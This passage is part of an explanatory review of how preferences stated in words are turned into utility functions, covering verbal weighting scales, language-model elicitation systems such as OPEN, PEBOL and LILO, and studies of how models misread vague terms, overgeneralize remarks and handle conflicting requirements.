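| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

These correlations are high, and higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. Other people who saw all of someone's choices were less accurate about that person's weights, which suggests that people have some direct access to their reasons and don't just infer them from their own behaviour. Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Only 40 percent of them weighed all the attributes in the textbook way, and people's reports of which shortcuts they had used were only weakly related to the shortcuts that best explained their choices. An engineer may therefore be right that accuracy and delay matter about equally in their choices,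 but wrong that they trade one for the other at a steady rate.

The participants had an advantage over someone facing an empty text box, because they had just made 100 choices and the researchers gave them the list of attributes. The results show that people can describe the weights behind recent choices, which is easier than predicting what will matter in a future decision.

Asking for reasons may also change the preference. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with experts' rankings than students who only rated them. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people focus on reasons that are easy to put into words, even if those reasons had little to do with their original reaction. Experts are a questionable standard for someone else's taste, but the result is a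 good reason to let the engineer choose between two models before asking why.

### Stated weights and inferred weights

Marketing researchers have for decades compared two ways of finding out how important each attribute of a product is to people. One is to ask them directly. The other, called conjoint analysis, is to infer the weights from their judgements of whole products. One might expect the inferred weights to predict purchases better, since judging a whole product is closer to buying one.

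Stated weights have predicted preferences surprisingly well. Researchers tried to improve on them by running a conjoint analysis on the attributes people said were most important to them, then combining the results with the stated weights for all attributes. The stated weights alone predicted slightly better, although the difference was not significant. Srinivasan and Netzer, in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, developed an online version for products with ten or more attributes that adapts its questions to earlier answers. It predicted substantially better than existing methods for such products.

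A likely reason is that inferring many weights takes many judgements. When two products differ in twelve ways, a single choice between them reveals little about which difference mattered, while a direct question can isolate one attribute, such as warranty length. But stated weights don't always predict better. Park, Ding and Rao (2007), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Complex Products*, had the same people use both a standard stated-weights method and an online task based on upgrading a product, and the upgrading task predicted better. How the questions are designed seems to matter at least as much as whether they are direct.

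What people say they like can also differ considerably from what their behaviour suggests. *Towards Evaluating User Profiling Methods Based on Explicit Ratings on Item Features* (2019) compared people's stated preferences for film genres with profiles that software had inferred. Even the best software's profiles were on average only 58 percent similar to the stated preferences. This figure doesn't show whether the profiles or the stated preferences were wrong. Someone who says they love documentaries but watches comedies may misjudge their own taste, or may watch films with a partner who hates documentaries.

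### What silence means

The engineer mentions delay and accuracy, but not memory use, the programming language or whether the model reveals customers' personal data. They may not care about the programming language. They may care about personal data so much that it seemed too obvious to mention. And they may have forgotten about memory use, and may remember it only when a model doesn't fit on the company's servers.

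A system that gives an unmentioned attribute a weight of zero treats the engineer as indifferent to it. If an attribute is as likely to matter as not, and the engineer mentions 60 percent of the attributes that matter and none of the others, an unmentioned attribute still has a 29 percent chance of mattering. The chance would be much higher for personal data, because it is more likely to matter to begin with and because people tend to leave out what everyone takes for granted.

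Forgetting seems to be common. In the article task of Li, Tamkin and colleagues, people who had written a description of their preferences rated how well it covered them at 5.3 out of 7 on average. After they saw the test articles, the average fell to 3.9. For the question about stealing bread, it fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant in the email task wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant had probably listed the endings that came to mind rather than stated a strict rule.

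The obvious remedy is to ask about the attributes the person left out. The engineer could compare two models that differ only in memory use, or answer "Is there anything you would take for granted in any model we deploy?" The comparison tests one attribute that the system already includes. The open question might reveal attributes that the system doesn't include, but the engineer could forget the same ones again.

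### How questions steer the answer

The question "What delay would be unacceptable?" assumes that there is a limit. An engineer who had never thought about one might answer "200", and the system would treat a number made up on the spot as a firm requirement. The question "How does delay affect your choice?" makes it easier to answer that longer delays are gradually worse, or that delay doesn't matter.

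In a position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. They cite sixty years of research showing that people give answers without having a real opinion, construct preferences from cues in the situation and interpret the same question differently, and they say these failures are common for judgements about values. If, before the interview, the engineer had no view about delay, better wording could not uncover one.

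Questions also determine which subjects the interview covers. In one of the GATE conversations, a participant told the language model Mixtral that they loved post-apocalyptic fiction. Mixtral's questions stayed on that subject for more than ten turns. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, the next question was whether they had read articles about how running builds resilience in emergencies. The long conversation gave little information about what else the participant might want to read.

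Some evidence suggests that interviews don't change people's views much. Li, Tamkin and colleagues compared participants who had talked to a language model with participants who had written a description on their own. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each test case. However, comparing groups would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out.

Answering questions can also make people check the resulting recommendations less carefully. In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement, such as having the lock installed within a week. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, spent less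 time checking and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. Part of this effect may have arisen because their recommendations followed the preferences they had just given.

Among people who had answered questions, more overlooked a broken requirement and accepted the recommendation if the assistant had asked about that part of the decision. For example, a recommendation could respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves and still miss the deadline. Similarly, an engineer who has just explained how to trade delay against accuracy might approve a model that fits that trade-off perfectly but takes 230 milliseconds to respond.

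## Turning the words into a utility function

Before language models could translate free text, elicitation methods usually limited people to a short list of phrases, so that a table or a simple calculation could turn their answers into numbers.

### Fixed verbal scales

Thomas Saaty developed the best-known method of this kind, the analytic hierarchy process, in the 1970s. People compare attributes two at a time and pick a phrase that stands for a ratio. "Equally important" counts as 1, "moderately more important" as 3, "strongly" as 5, "very strongly" as 7 and "extremely" as 9. The even numbers are for answers in between.

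Suppose the engineer says that delay is moderately more important than accuracy and strongly more important than memory use, and that accuracy is moderately more important than memory use. Each attribute's weight is the cube root of the product of the numbers in its row of the table below, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Saaty's own procedure uses matrix algebra but gives the same weights when there are three attributes.

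| | Delay | Accuracy | Memory use | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Memory use | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

These answers are slightly inconsistent. If delay is 3 times as important as accuracy, and accuracy is 3 times as important as memory use, then delay should be 9 times as important as memory use, but the engineer's answer stands for 5. Saaty's consistency ratio compares such discrepancies with those in tables of random answers. Here it is 0.03, well under the usual limit of 0.10. The scale may be at fault, since few people would expect two moderate differences to make an extreme one.

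The weights also depend on the numbers assigned to the words, which the engineer never chose. If "moderately" stood for 2 and "strongly" for 3, the same answers would give delay a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.64. How important an attribute is also depends on how much the options differ on it. Delay matters a great deal if the options range from 40 to 300 milliseconds and hardly at all if they range from 40 to 45, but the phrase "more important" doesn't distinguish the two cases.

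MACBETH, which Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick developed in the 1990s, derives the numbers from people's judgments instead of fixing them in advance. People say how much more attractive one option is than another, using six categories from "very weak" to "extreme". A program then searches for utilities in which every difference in a higher category is larger than every difference in a lower one. Suppose the engineer calls the gaps between B and A and between A and C very weak, the gap between B and C weak, and all the gaps to D extreme. The smallest utilities that leave one unit for each step between categories are 0 for D, 6 for C, 7 for A and 8 for B.

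This puts C 75 percent of the way from D to B, although the true figure is 88 percent. The engineer's words fit 75, 88 or 95 percent equally well, because "extreme" has no upper limit. MACBETH therefore shows people the proposed scale and lets them adjust it.

### What a translator model can produce

Neither method has a place for "over 200 is unusable". A language model can read that sentence, but someone still has to decide what it should produce. Researchers have tried several designs:

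| Design | What the language model produces | How the system gets utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Direct scores | A number for each outcome | Uses the numbers, or fits a smooth function to them |
| Pairwise labels | Judgements such as "B is better than A" | Finds utilities that make the labels probable |
| Feature weights | A list of features, and each option's values on them | Learns a weight for each feature from the person's choices |
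| Beliefs about listed items | The probability that each item fits a stated preference | Adds up the evidence for and against each item |
| Learned space | A direction, such as "farther from the stove" | Gives higher utility to behaviour in that direction |

It is also possible to do without a utility function and predict answers straight from the conversation, as Li and colleagues did.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it is better to keep an explicit record of the person's preferences. Its system, OPEN, learns which news articles someone would like to read. A language model first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. Each feature has an unknown weight, and an article's utility is the sum of its feature values, each multiplied by its weight.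 Each weight starts with a probability distribution centred on zero, which is wider for features that the language model ranked higher.

Each question asks the person to choose between an article with two of the features and an article with another two. There are 990 such questions, and OPEN picks the one with the highest expected information about the weights. The language model puts the question into ordinary English and makes up an example article for each side. The person picks a side, and the system updates the weights using the Bradley–Terry model. The person's answers are plain comparisons, so OPEN uses language mostly to explain the system's questions to the person.

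In the experiment, about 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then made 15 choices between real *New York Times* articles. As in the GATE experiments, the measure favoured methods that learned quickly. Given the same questions and answers, OPEN's weights predicted the choices better than GPT-4 did from the transcript. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked much better than comparisons, but comparisons with explicit weights worked better still. The study did not test open answers with explicit weights, because OPEN can't process open answers.

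The predictions were significantly worse for people whose questions showed the features of each option as a list of ones and zeros, which they had to interpret themselves. One of them wrote, "I was thoroughly confused."

Handa and colleagues also asked people to rank the ten features by importance, then used a fixed formula to turn the rankings into weights. These weights predicted choices poorly. But a ranking doesn't show how much more important one feature is than another, and OPEN's own weights also lost accuracy when the researchers kept only their order. The poor predictions therefore may not contradict Morris and colleagues' finding that people can report their weights fairly well.

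A weighted sum can represent the engineer's exchange rate exactly, but it can represent the limit only if "delay over 200 milliseconds" is one of the features. OPEN fixes its features before the first question, so an engineer who thought of the limit halfway through could not add it.

### Beliefs about listed items

If the options are a fixed list with written descriptions, a system can keep a separate utility estimate for each item. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called PEBOL. Every item starts with a count of α = 1 in its favour and β = 1 against it, so its estimated utility, α/(α + β), starts at 0.5. The two counts also define a probability distribution, which narrows as they grow.

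To choose a question, PEBOL first picks an item that looks good or whose utility is uncertain. One of its rules, Thompson sampling, randomly draws a plausible utility for every item and picks the item with the highest draw. A language model then extracts an aspect of up to three words from that item's description and asks about it, for example "Are you interested in movies with patriotic themes?" After the person answers yes or no, a smaller language model estimates the probability *w* that each item's description implies the stated preference. PEBOL adds *w* to the item's α and 1 − *w* to its β. If *w* is 0.9 for one film and 0.2 for another, the films' estimated utilities move from 0.5 to 0.63 and 0.40.

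Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL only on simulated people. GPT-3.5 simulated 100 users, each of whom liked exactly one of 100 items. After ten questions, each system recommended ten items and scored 1 if the item the user liked came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and 0 if it was missing. Random recommendations would score about 0.03 on average.

| Items | PEBOL | GPT-3.5 alone | Gemini Pro alone |
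|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Films | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Recipes | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

PEBOL used GPT-3.5 to write its questions, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-3.5 alone, and there the explicit beliefs clearly helped. PEBOL's lead over Gemini Pro, a newer model at the time, was small for films and recipes. PEBOL also depended on a simple list of the aspects it had already asked about. Without the list, its score for restaurants fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

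A more basic weakness is that every answer counts the same. Suppose the engineer has stated ten preferences, and the descriptions make it certain which models satisfy which ones. A model that satisfies nine but exceeds the 200-millisecond limit gets a utility of 10/12, or 0.83. A model that meets the limit but misses two minor preferences gets 9/12, or 0.75. PEBOL would recommend the first model, because a yes or a no doesn't indicate how much a preference matters.

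### Directions in a learned space

Some remarks describe a change. "Move farther from the stove" doesn't specify where a robot's arm should be, only which way to correct it. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, represent each recorded movement as a point φ in an abstract space and each phrase as an arrow ψ in the same space. They learn both from examples that consist of two movements, A and B, and a phrase describing how B differs from A. Training minimizes

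−ln σ(ψ · (φ(B) − φ(A))),

which is small when the arrow points from A towards B. The phrases describe differences and imply nothing about preferences, so "faster" is a correct phrase for a pair even if everyone wants a slower robot. On new examples from two simulated robots, the arrow pointed the right way 85 and 83 percent of the time.

To learn what a particular person wants, the robot shows one movement and the person comments on it. Adding the phrase's arrow to the movement's point gives φ + ψ, an imaginary movement with the requested change. The system treats the comment as a comparison in which the person preferred the imaginary movement to the real one. It then adds comparisons between the requested change and others the person could have requested. If someone asks for more distance from the stove when they could have asked for more speed, the extra distance is probably the bigger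 improvement. Jeon and colleagues reason from unchosen alternatives in the same way. In simulations, using both kinds of comparison worked better than using either alone.

Training pushes all the arrows towards the same length, so an arrow's length can't distinguish "a little farther" from "much farther". The design also has no arrow for a trade-off such as "20 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy".

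Unlike most work on free text, this method was tested with real people in a direct comparison with pairwise choice. Ten people taught a robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each spent 20 rounds commenting on single movements and 20 rounds choosing between two movements, and half started with each format. Every five rounds, they rated the movement that the system estimated to be best so far.

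These ratings were significantly higher over the session when people commented. Comments also took 11.3 percent less time per round than comparisons, including typing, probably because people had only one movement to watch. In a survey afterwards, the comment method scored 23.9 percent higher on average. Nine people considered comments time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, against six for comments.

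The same ten people had already taken part in another study, improving the robot's movements through comments alone. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, the journal version of the work, that this may have biased the result. Practice with comments could easily have helped the comment method. The system also had only 32 recorded movements to choose from, so the study doesn't show how well comments work when the possibilities are nearly endless.

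Hirota and colleagues added a rule for showing people the movement that should draw the most informative comment. Ten people tried it, and their survey scores were 8 percent higher on average than with random movements. Their ratings of the robot's best movement also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. The method still requires each comment to concern a single feature, and it can't interpret "Be careful around that stove", which might mean moving away or slowing down.

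### LILO, step by step

OPEN, PEBOL and the robot system all restrict what the person can usefully say. LILO, which Kobalczyk and colleagues developed, accepts any text and has the language model turn it into pairwise labels. It works as follows:

1. Before the first experiment, the language model asks the decision maker about their goals.
2. The system tries a batch of settings, chosen at random, and records the outcomes.
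3. The language model reads all the outcomes and all the earlier answers, then writes new questions. It may ask the person to clarify a goal, rank some outcomes, rate one of them or explain how to improve it.
4. The decision maker replies in free text.
5. The language model summarizes everything the person has written, in terms that are as quantitative as possible. It then looks at pairs of observed outcomes, one pair at a time, and decides which outcome the person would prefer. It labels up to 64 pairs per round.
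6. A Gaussian process with the probit response model finds utilities that fit the labels.
7. An acquisition function chooses the next batch of settings. The system runs the experiments and returns to step 3.

The Gaussian process maps settings directly to utility, so the system doesn't have to model how a learning rate affects accuracy or delay. Outcomes can therefore also be texts or images, as long as the language model can compare them. In every round, the system discards its old labels and makes new ones from the whole conversation, so a later clarification can correct an earlier misreading. When labels are limited, the system can use a version of EUBO to choose which pairs to label. This helped more as the number of labels per round fell from 32 to 8.

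Suppose the engineer's four models came from the first batch, and the engineer replies, "over 200 is unusable; below that, 20 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy". A reasonable summary is that utility equals accuracy minus a twentieth of the delay, and that any delay over 200 milliseconds rules a model out. The four models form six pairs, and this summary labels all six correctly.

The next batch produces two more models. E has an accuracy of 93 percent and a delay of 150 milliseconds, and F has an accuracy of 90 percent and a delay of 210 milliseconds. Adding them to the first four creates nine new pairs, and the engineer's earlier sentence is enough to decide eight of them. For example, E is worse than A and better than C.

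The ninth pair is D and F. Both are over the limit, and the engineer gave no exchange rate for that range. The language model can't answer "tie" or "don't know", so it has to guess. The guess hardly matters here, because the true utilities are 70 and 69.5, but the Gaussian process receives it in the same form as the eight labels that follow from the sentence.

The labels also leave out much of what the engineer wrote. Like a person's own comparisons, they don't include the exchange rate or show that one gap is 15 points and another is 1. The Gaussian process will tend to smooth out the sudden drop at 200 milliseconds.

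Kobalczyk and colleagues tested two versions in which the language model kept using the text and proposed the next settings itself, either from the conversation alone or with the Gaussian process's estimated utilities as well. Both started well on some problems where the outcomes had a familiar meaning, but they generally made little progress after that.

### Results on ten simulated problems

Each of the ten test problems combined a way of producing outcomes with a utility function. Some concerned car safety, indoor climate or the design of neural networks, and others were purely mathematical. Each had 5 to 8 settings and 3 to 11 measured outcomes. A run lasted eight rounds, with as many experiments in each round as the problem had settings.

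In each round, LILO used two questions, one rival method received two error-free comparisons, and another received the exact utilities of two outcomes. Averaged over 32 runs per problem, LILO found good settings faster than either rival, and its lead was clearest in the early rounds.

The researchers checked the labels against the true utilities on three of the problems. In the first round, 85 percent were correct, and this rose above 90 percent as the conversation continued. That is a high rate for labels that required no extra work from the decision maker. But the average doesn't show where the mistakes were, and a mistake about the two best outcomes matters more than one about two poor ones.

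The system also found better settings with pairwise labels than with direct scores, and was better at identifying the best outcome so far. For the direct scores, the language model estimated the probability that the decision maker would be satisfied with each outcome, and the system used this probability as the utility. Kobalczyk and colleagues compare the advantage of pairwise labels to findings that people judge more consistently when they compare than when they rate.

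There are simpler explanations, though. The language model scored all the outcomes in a single reply but compared each pair in a separate one, so the pairwise version used far more computation. The probability of satisfaction also has the same weakness as the engineer's ratings, because it would give A, B and C nearly the same score.

The most striking result is that LILO, with one question per round, did as well in the early rounds as rival methods that received 8 to 16 comparisons or exact utilities per round, and sometimes better. However, no problem had more than eight experiments per round, so eight exact utilities covered every new outcome. LILO's Gaussian process receives only labels for outcomes already observed, and a label can't contain more information about two outcomes than their exact utilities do.

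LILO could therefore match this rival if its labels were nearly as good as exact utilities. Any lead over the rival must have another cause, such as how the two methods model utilities or choose experiments. For instance, the rivals fitted one Gaussian process to the feedback and a second to the predictions of the first, while LILO fitted only one.

LILO's lead also shrank over time. In runs extended to 16 rounds, the numeric methods caught up and in some cases overtook it. Kobalczyk and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what a language model can learn from a prompt. More numeric feedback keeps improving a numeric method's accuracy, but a translator model that has misinterpreted something may keep producing the same wrong labels. The lead also depended on the acquisition function. With Thompson sampling, LILO performed about as well as the method with exact utilities and was slightly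 ahead only at the start.

LILO can also use advice about the settings. If an expert suggests good ranges, the language model can choose the first batch from within them, which gave the search a much better start in the experiments. The experimenters worked out these ranges from the best tenth of 5,000 random settings, so the advice was always sound. A real expert would sometimes suggest the wrong ranges and misdirect the search.

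### What the simulated decision maker knew

The language model Llama 3.3 70B played the decision maker in these tests. Its prompt contained a description of the true utility function and a table with the exact utility of every outcome so far. It had instructions to analyse the shape of the function before answering, but not to reveal the formula. An engineer has no such table and may be wrong about why one model seems better than another.

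The researchers also wrote the decision maker's first message themselves. This message revealed different amounts about the utility function in three problems with the same outcomes. The table shows the best true utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, that each method found after eight rounds.

| Utility function | What the first message revealed | LILO | Comparisons | Exact utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
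| Closeness to an ideal point | The ideal point | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Steep gains up to a target, small gains beyond it | The target for each measurement | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Product of beta curves, so one low value spoils the total | Every measurement should be close to 1, and none should be low | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

LILO's lead was by far the largest where the message named the ideal point. Anyone who knows that point can rank every outcome with a formula for its distance from the point, without further questions or a translator model. On the other two problems, LILO was ahead after the second round, but by the eighth it was only level with the method that used exact utilities.

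The first message may not explain the whole difference. The distance problem also left more room for improvement, since the random first batch reached only 0.28 there, compared with 0.65 and 0.61 on the other two problems. Rerunning the distance problem with a vaguer first message could separate the two explanations.

On the indoor-climate problems, the simulated decision maker's first message was vague, with only a request to keep all the measurements within their comfort preferences. The later replies were also less precise, and not always accurate. In one conversation, the simulated office worker asked for a floor temperature of 22 to 24 degrees, then called 20 to 22 perfect, then preferred 20 to 24. Under the true utility function, all temperatures from 19 to 26 degrees were equally good. So the simulated decision maker didn't always reveal the true utility function, and these problems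 are among the ten on which LILO did well overall.

LILO's numeric rivals also had advantages that no real system would have, because people make mistakes when they compare options and can't report exact utilities. This counts in LILO's favour, and it is why Kobalczyk and colleagues call the rival methods gold standards. But the test doesn't show which method's performance would drop more with real people, who also exaggerate, forget attributes and write things like "it should be fast but still accurate".

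The results also didn't depend on using the same language model to write and translate the replies. When Llama 4 Scout or Qwen3 14B translated replies written by Llama 3.3, the scores after eight rounds stayed within 0.03 of those in the table. The only clear drop was on the beta-curve problem, where Qwen3 14B reached 0.73, slightly below both numeric methods. The researchers couldn't test models with about 8 billion parameters because these often failed to return their answers in the required format.

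In a further experiment, the outcomes were summaries of news articles, and the settings controlled how a language model wrote them. LILO matched rival methods that received every possible comparison or every exact utility in each round. This shows that LILO can run on text, but it is weak evidence that the feedback made it work, because the translator model was given a reference summary of each article along with the decision maker's comments. Overlap with that reference made up 70 percent of the weight in the utility function, before a penalty for unfinished sentences, so the translator model could have ranked many of the summaries correctly without the comments.

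## How the translation can change what the person meant

Suppose a translator model has to rank the engineer's four models from one sentence: "over 200 is unusable; below that, 20 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy". The table compares the correct reading with three wrong ones.

| Reading | Order | Correct labels out of 6 | Points lost by deploying the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the engineer meant | B A C D | 6 | 0 |
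| Faster is always better | C B A D | 4 | 2 |
| No limit, and 100 milliseconds is worth a point of accuracy | D A B C | 2 | 17 |
| No limit, but the right exchange rate | B A C D | 6 | 0 |

A translator that interprets the delay limit as "faster is always better" gets two thirds of the labels right, but both of its mistakes put C above a better model, so the system deploys C instead of B. The share of correct labels is a poor measure of the harm done by a mistranslation. The order B, D, C, A has only three correct labels but does no harm, because the best model still comes first.

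The second misreading is much worse. With no limit on delay and only a small penalty for it, D's accuracy outweighs its 300 milliseconds, and the engineer gets the one model they had called unusable.

The last misreading does no harm at first. D comes last even without the limit, so the ranking of these four models doesn't reveal the mistake. But if the next training run produces a model with 99 percent accuracy and a delay of 210 milliseconds, the system will score it 88.5 and choose it over B. Its true utility is 78.5, which is 8.5 points lower than B's.

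### Filling in what the person left out

A translator model that has to label every pair must choose even when the person's description doesn't say which option they'd prefer. The engineer never mentioned memory use, so if two models differ only in memory, the translator has to rely on general knowledge, such as that smaller models are usually preferable. The engineer may have memory to spare and not share that preference, but the label looks exactly like one that follows from the engineer's own words.

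These assumptions can be useful. On simulated problems about cars and indoor climate, Kobalczyk and colleagues gave the language model a message that only explained what the settings and outcomes were. The search started better when the model used this message to choose the first experiments than when they were chosen at random. General knowledge works well for people with ordinary preferences but works against people with unusual ones, whom a system most needs to ask.

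A model's beliefs can also affect how it reads what the person did say. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Belem and colleagues, in which language models estimated a speaker's confidence from words such as "likely". The models gave higher estimates when they believed the speaker's statement than when they didn't. People do this too, but much less. If the engineer writes that users will probably tolerate 150 milliseconds, a translator model that believes otherwise might give "probably" too little weight.

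One way to recognize an assumption is that the label would be the same if the engineer had written nothing at all.

### Putting numbers on vague words

Suppose the engineer had written only, "I can accept a bit more delay if the accuracy is really good." Model A is 2 points more accurate than B and 60 milliseconds slower. Whether the engineer should get A depends on whether 60 milliseconds counts as "a bit," and we can't tell that from the sentence.

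The closest evidence on how language models read such words comes from words for probability. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but somewhat higher numbers than people for most of the others. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people.

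Even 37 would be wrong for many speakers. People's answers for "possible" fall into two groups, one near 0 and one near 50, so the average describes few of them. A translator model could match the human average and still misinterpret what a particular person meant.

Asking the models to explain their numbers made each model's numbers more consistent across attempts, but it increased the differences between models. Getting the same number from one model ten times is therefore weak evidence that the number is right.

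Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, studied words of degree, which are closer to what the engineer wrote. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and had to set a percentage. Tabach tried ten words, 30 times each. With the model's random variation turned off, these were the typical results:

| Words | Percentage chosen |
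|---|---|
| Slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50 |
| Moderately | 45 |
| Considerably, substantially, significantly | 60 to 70 |
| Drastically, dramatically | 70 |

The instruction didn't include the current percentage, so there was no baseline for increasing it "slightly". The model returned 50 anyway, which is another case of it supplying something the person hadn't specified. "Moderately" produced a lower number than "slightly", perhaps because the model treated it as a request for moderation.

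When Tabach did supply the current percentage, it usually affected the new setting more than the word did. Starting from 0 or 5 percent, strong words produced settings about 40 points higher than weak ones. Starting from 75 percent, all ten words led to 80. Some narrowing of the gap is reasonable because there is less room below 100, but someone who asks for a drastic increase probably expects more than someone who asks for a slight one. At 89 percent, the model made no change in 121 of 300 runs.

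This result comes from one model doing one task, and Tabach ranked the words himself without asking other people what they meant by them. In the control condition, where the instruction contained an exact number, the model applied it correctly every time. A system can therefore avoid much of the problem by asking the engineer how many milliseconds "a bit" means, although a number made up on the spot may be no better than the translator's guess.

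A translation from words to numbers looks suspicious if it gives the same number to two words that the person uses differently, or if it gives one word different numbers for no reason the person would recognize.

### Applying a remark too widely

The engineer also said, "For overnight jobs I would take D." If the summary omits "for overnight jobs", the system will also use D for live phone calls and lose 17 points.

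In *RLVF* (2024), Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues studied written feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." When they put this feedback in a language model's prompt, the model also followed it where it didn't apply. With existing methods, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed in other situations.

Their remedy, C3PO, used GPT-4 to write requests to which the remark applied and others that only looked similar. They then trained the model to change its answers to the first kind and keep its old answers to the second kind and to unrelated requests. The trained model followed the feedback about as well as a model with the remark in its prompt, and overgeneralized 30 percent less.

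Newer models still have the problem. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the stored preferences of fictional users, such as a liking for jokes, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages to recipients such as tax officials and banks. In one loan application, the model greeted the bank officer as "Financial Wizard". The table shows how often four of the models followed preferences that were out of place and ones that were appropriate, before and after the researchers told them to be selective.

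| Model | Out of place, before | Out of place, after | Appropriate, before | Appropriate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

The instruction helped a great deal and had little downside, so anyone who builds a translator model should include one. But it didn't eliminate the problem. In the two model families tested with and without step-by-step reasoning, reasoning made the models follow more preferences of both kinds.

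The models seem able to identify which preferences are out of place. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) used the same test, but first had the models judge only whether each preference applied. Gemma 4 31B correctly rejected 99 percent of the preferences that didn't apply. But when it wrote the messages, it used those same preferences so heavily that another language model rated their presence at 9.4 on a scale from 1 to 10.

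The researchers then asked models to decide before writing. This reduced the problem, but in most cases the decisions were still worse than when the models only had to decide. Correct rejections by Ministral 3 8B, a small model, fell from 84 to 19 percent. Merely mentioning in the prompt that an answer would come next made models more likely to apply a preference, though they could still tell the two kinds apart about as well as before. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's score for "apply" reduced the errors.

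A translator model should therefore probably determine what a remark covers in a separate step, before it produces any labels. Both studies tested written replies, so it isn't certain that labelling outcomes has the same effect.

When a remark is applied too broadly in text, the mistake is often easy to spot because the remark has nothing to do with the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes a lively home full of people and asks about a moody cat, and the reply brings in the stored preference. In a list of labels, the equivalent mistake is letting a comment about overnight jobs change the ranking for phone calls.

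### Turning a preference into a rule

A requirement excludes an option, while a preference only lowers its utility. When the engineer says "unusable", it sounds like a requirement, but the engineer means a 10-point penalty. A translator that takes the word literally can therefore reject a very good model that is just over the limit.

*ASTOR* (2026) examines the same distinction in systems that turn a written description of a problem into a mathematical one for a computer to solve. It reports that earlier methods often favoured hard constraints, and that their tests didn't check whether a language model could separate requirements from preferences. Its own benchmark, SoftOR, covers preferences expressed as a weighted penalty, such as the engineer's 10 points, or as a lexicographic order, in which solutions are compared on the most important goal first and on the next one only if they tie.

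Choosing the wrong one of these changes the result. If the engineer writes "speed comes first" and the translator makes the order lexicographic, any gain in speed outweighs any loss of accuracy. The ranking is then C, B, A, D, the same as for "faster is always better". The engineer may have meant only that delay has a large weight.

The opposite mistake can be worse. The engineer also wrote that C is the only model the licence allows the company to sell. If the translator turned this into one extra point for C, the score would be 86 to B's 87, and the company would deploy a model it has no right to sell.

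Labels alone are often not enough to distinguish a rule from a strong preference. When a strong preference has been mistaken for a rule, no improvement in other respects ever changes the verdict, but the same is true of a real rule, so only the person can say which it is.

### Settling a contradiction silently

Suppose the engineer writes in the first round that accuracy must be at least 90 percent, and in the third that the model must take no more than 50 milliseconds. None of the four models meets both conditions. If the translator drops the first condition, only C is left, and if it drops the second, B will probably be chosen.

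Either choice loses information. The engineer may have changed their mind, been thinking of two different services, or stated one of the limits more firmly than they meant. Asking the engineer one question would show which, but a label such as "C is better than B" cannot record that two statements conflict.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, tested how language models handle contradictory demands by adding them to instructions, such as asking for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Most of the commercial models did well when asked whether an instruction contained a conflict. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms.

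When the models simply received the instructions, they mentioned conflicts much less often. With one or two conflicts present, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model in this part of the study, mentioned them 45 percent of the time, asking the user to clarify in 36 percent of cases and settling the conflict itself and saying so in 9 percent. As with out-of-place preferences, the models could identify the problem when that was their only task but often ignored it when they had to produce something.

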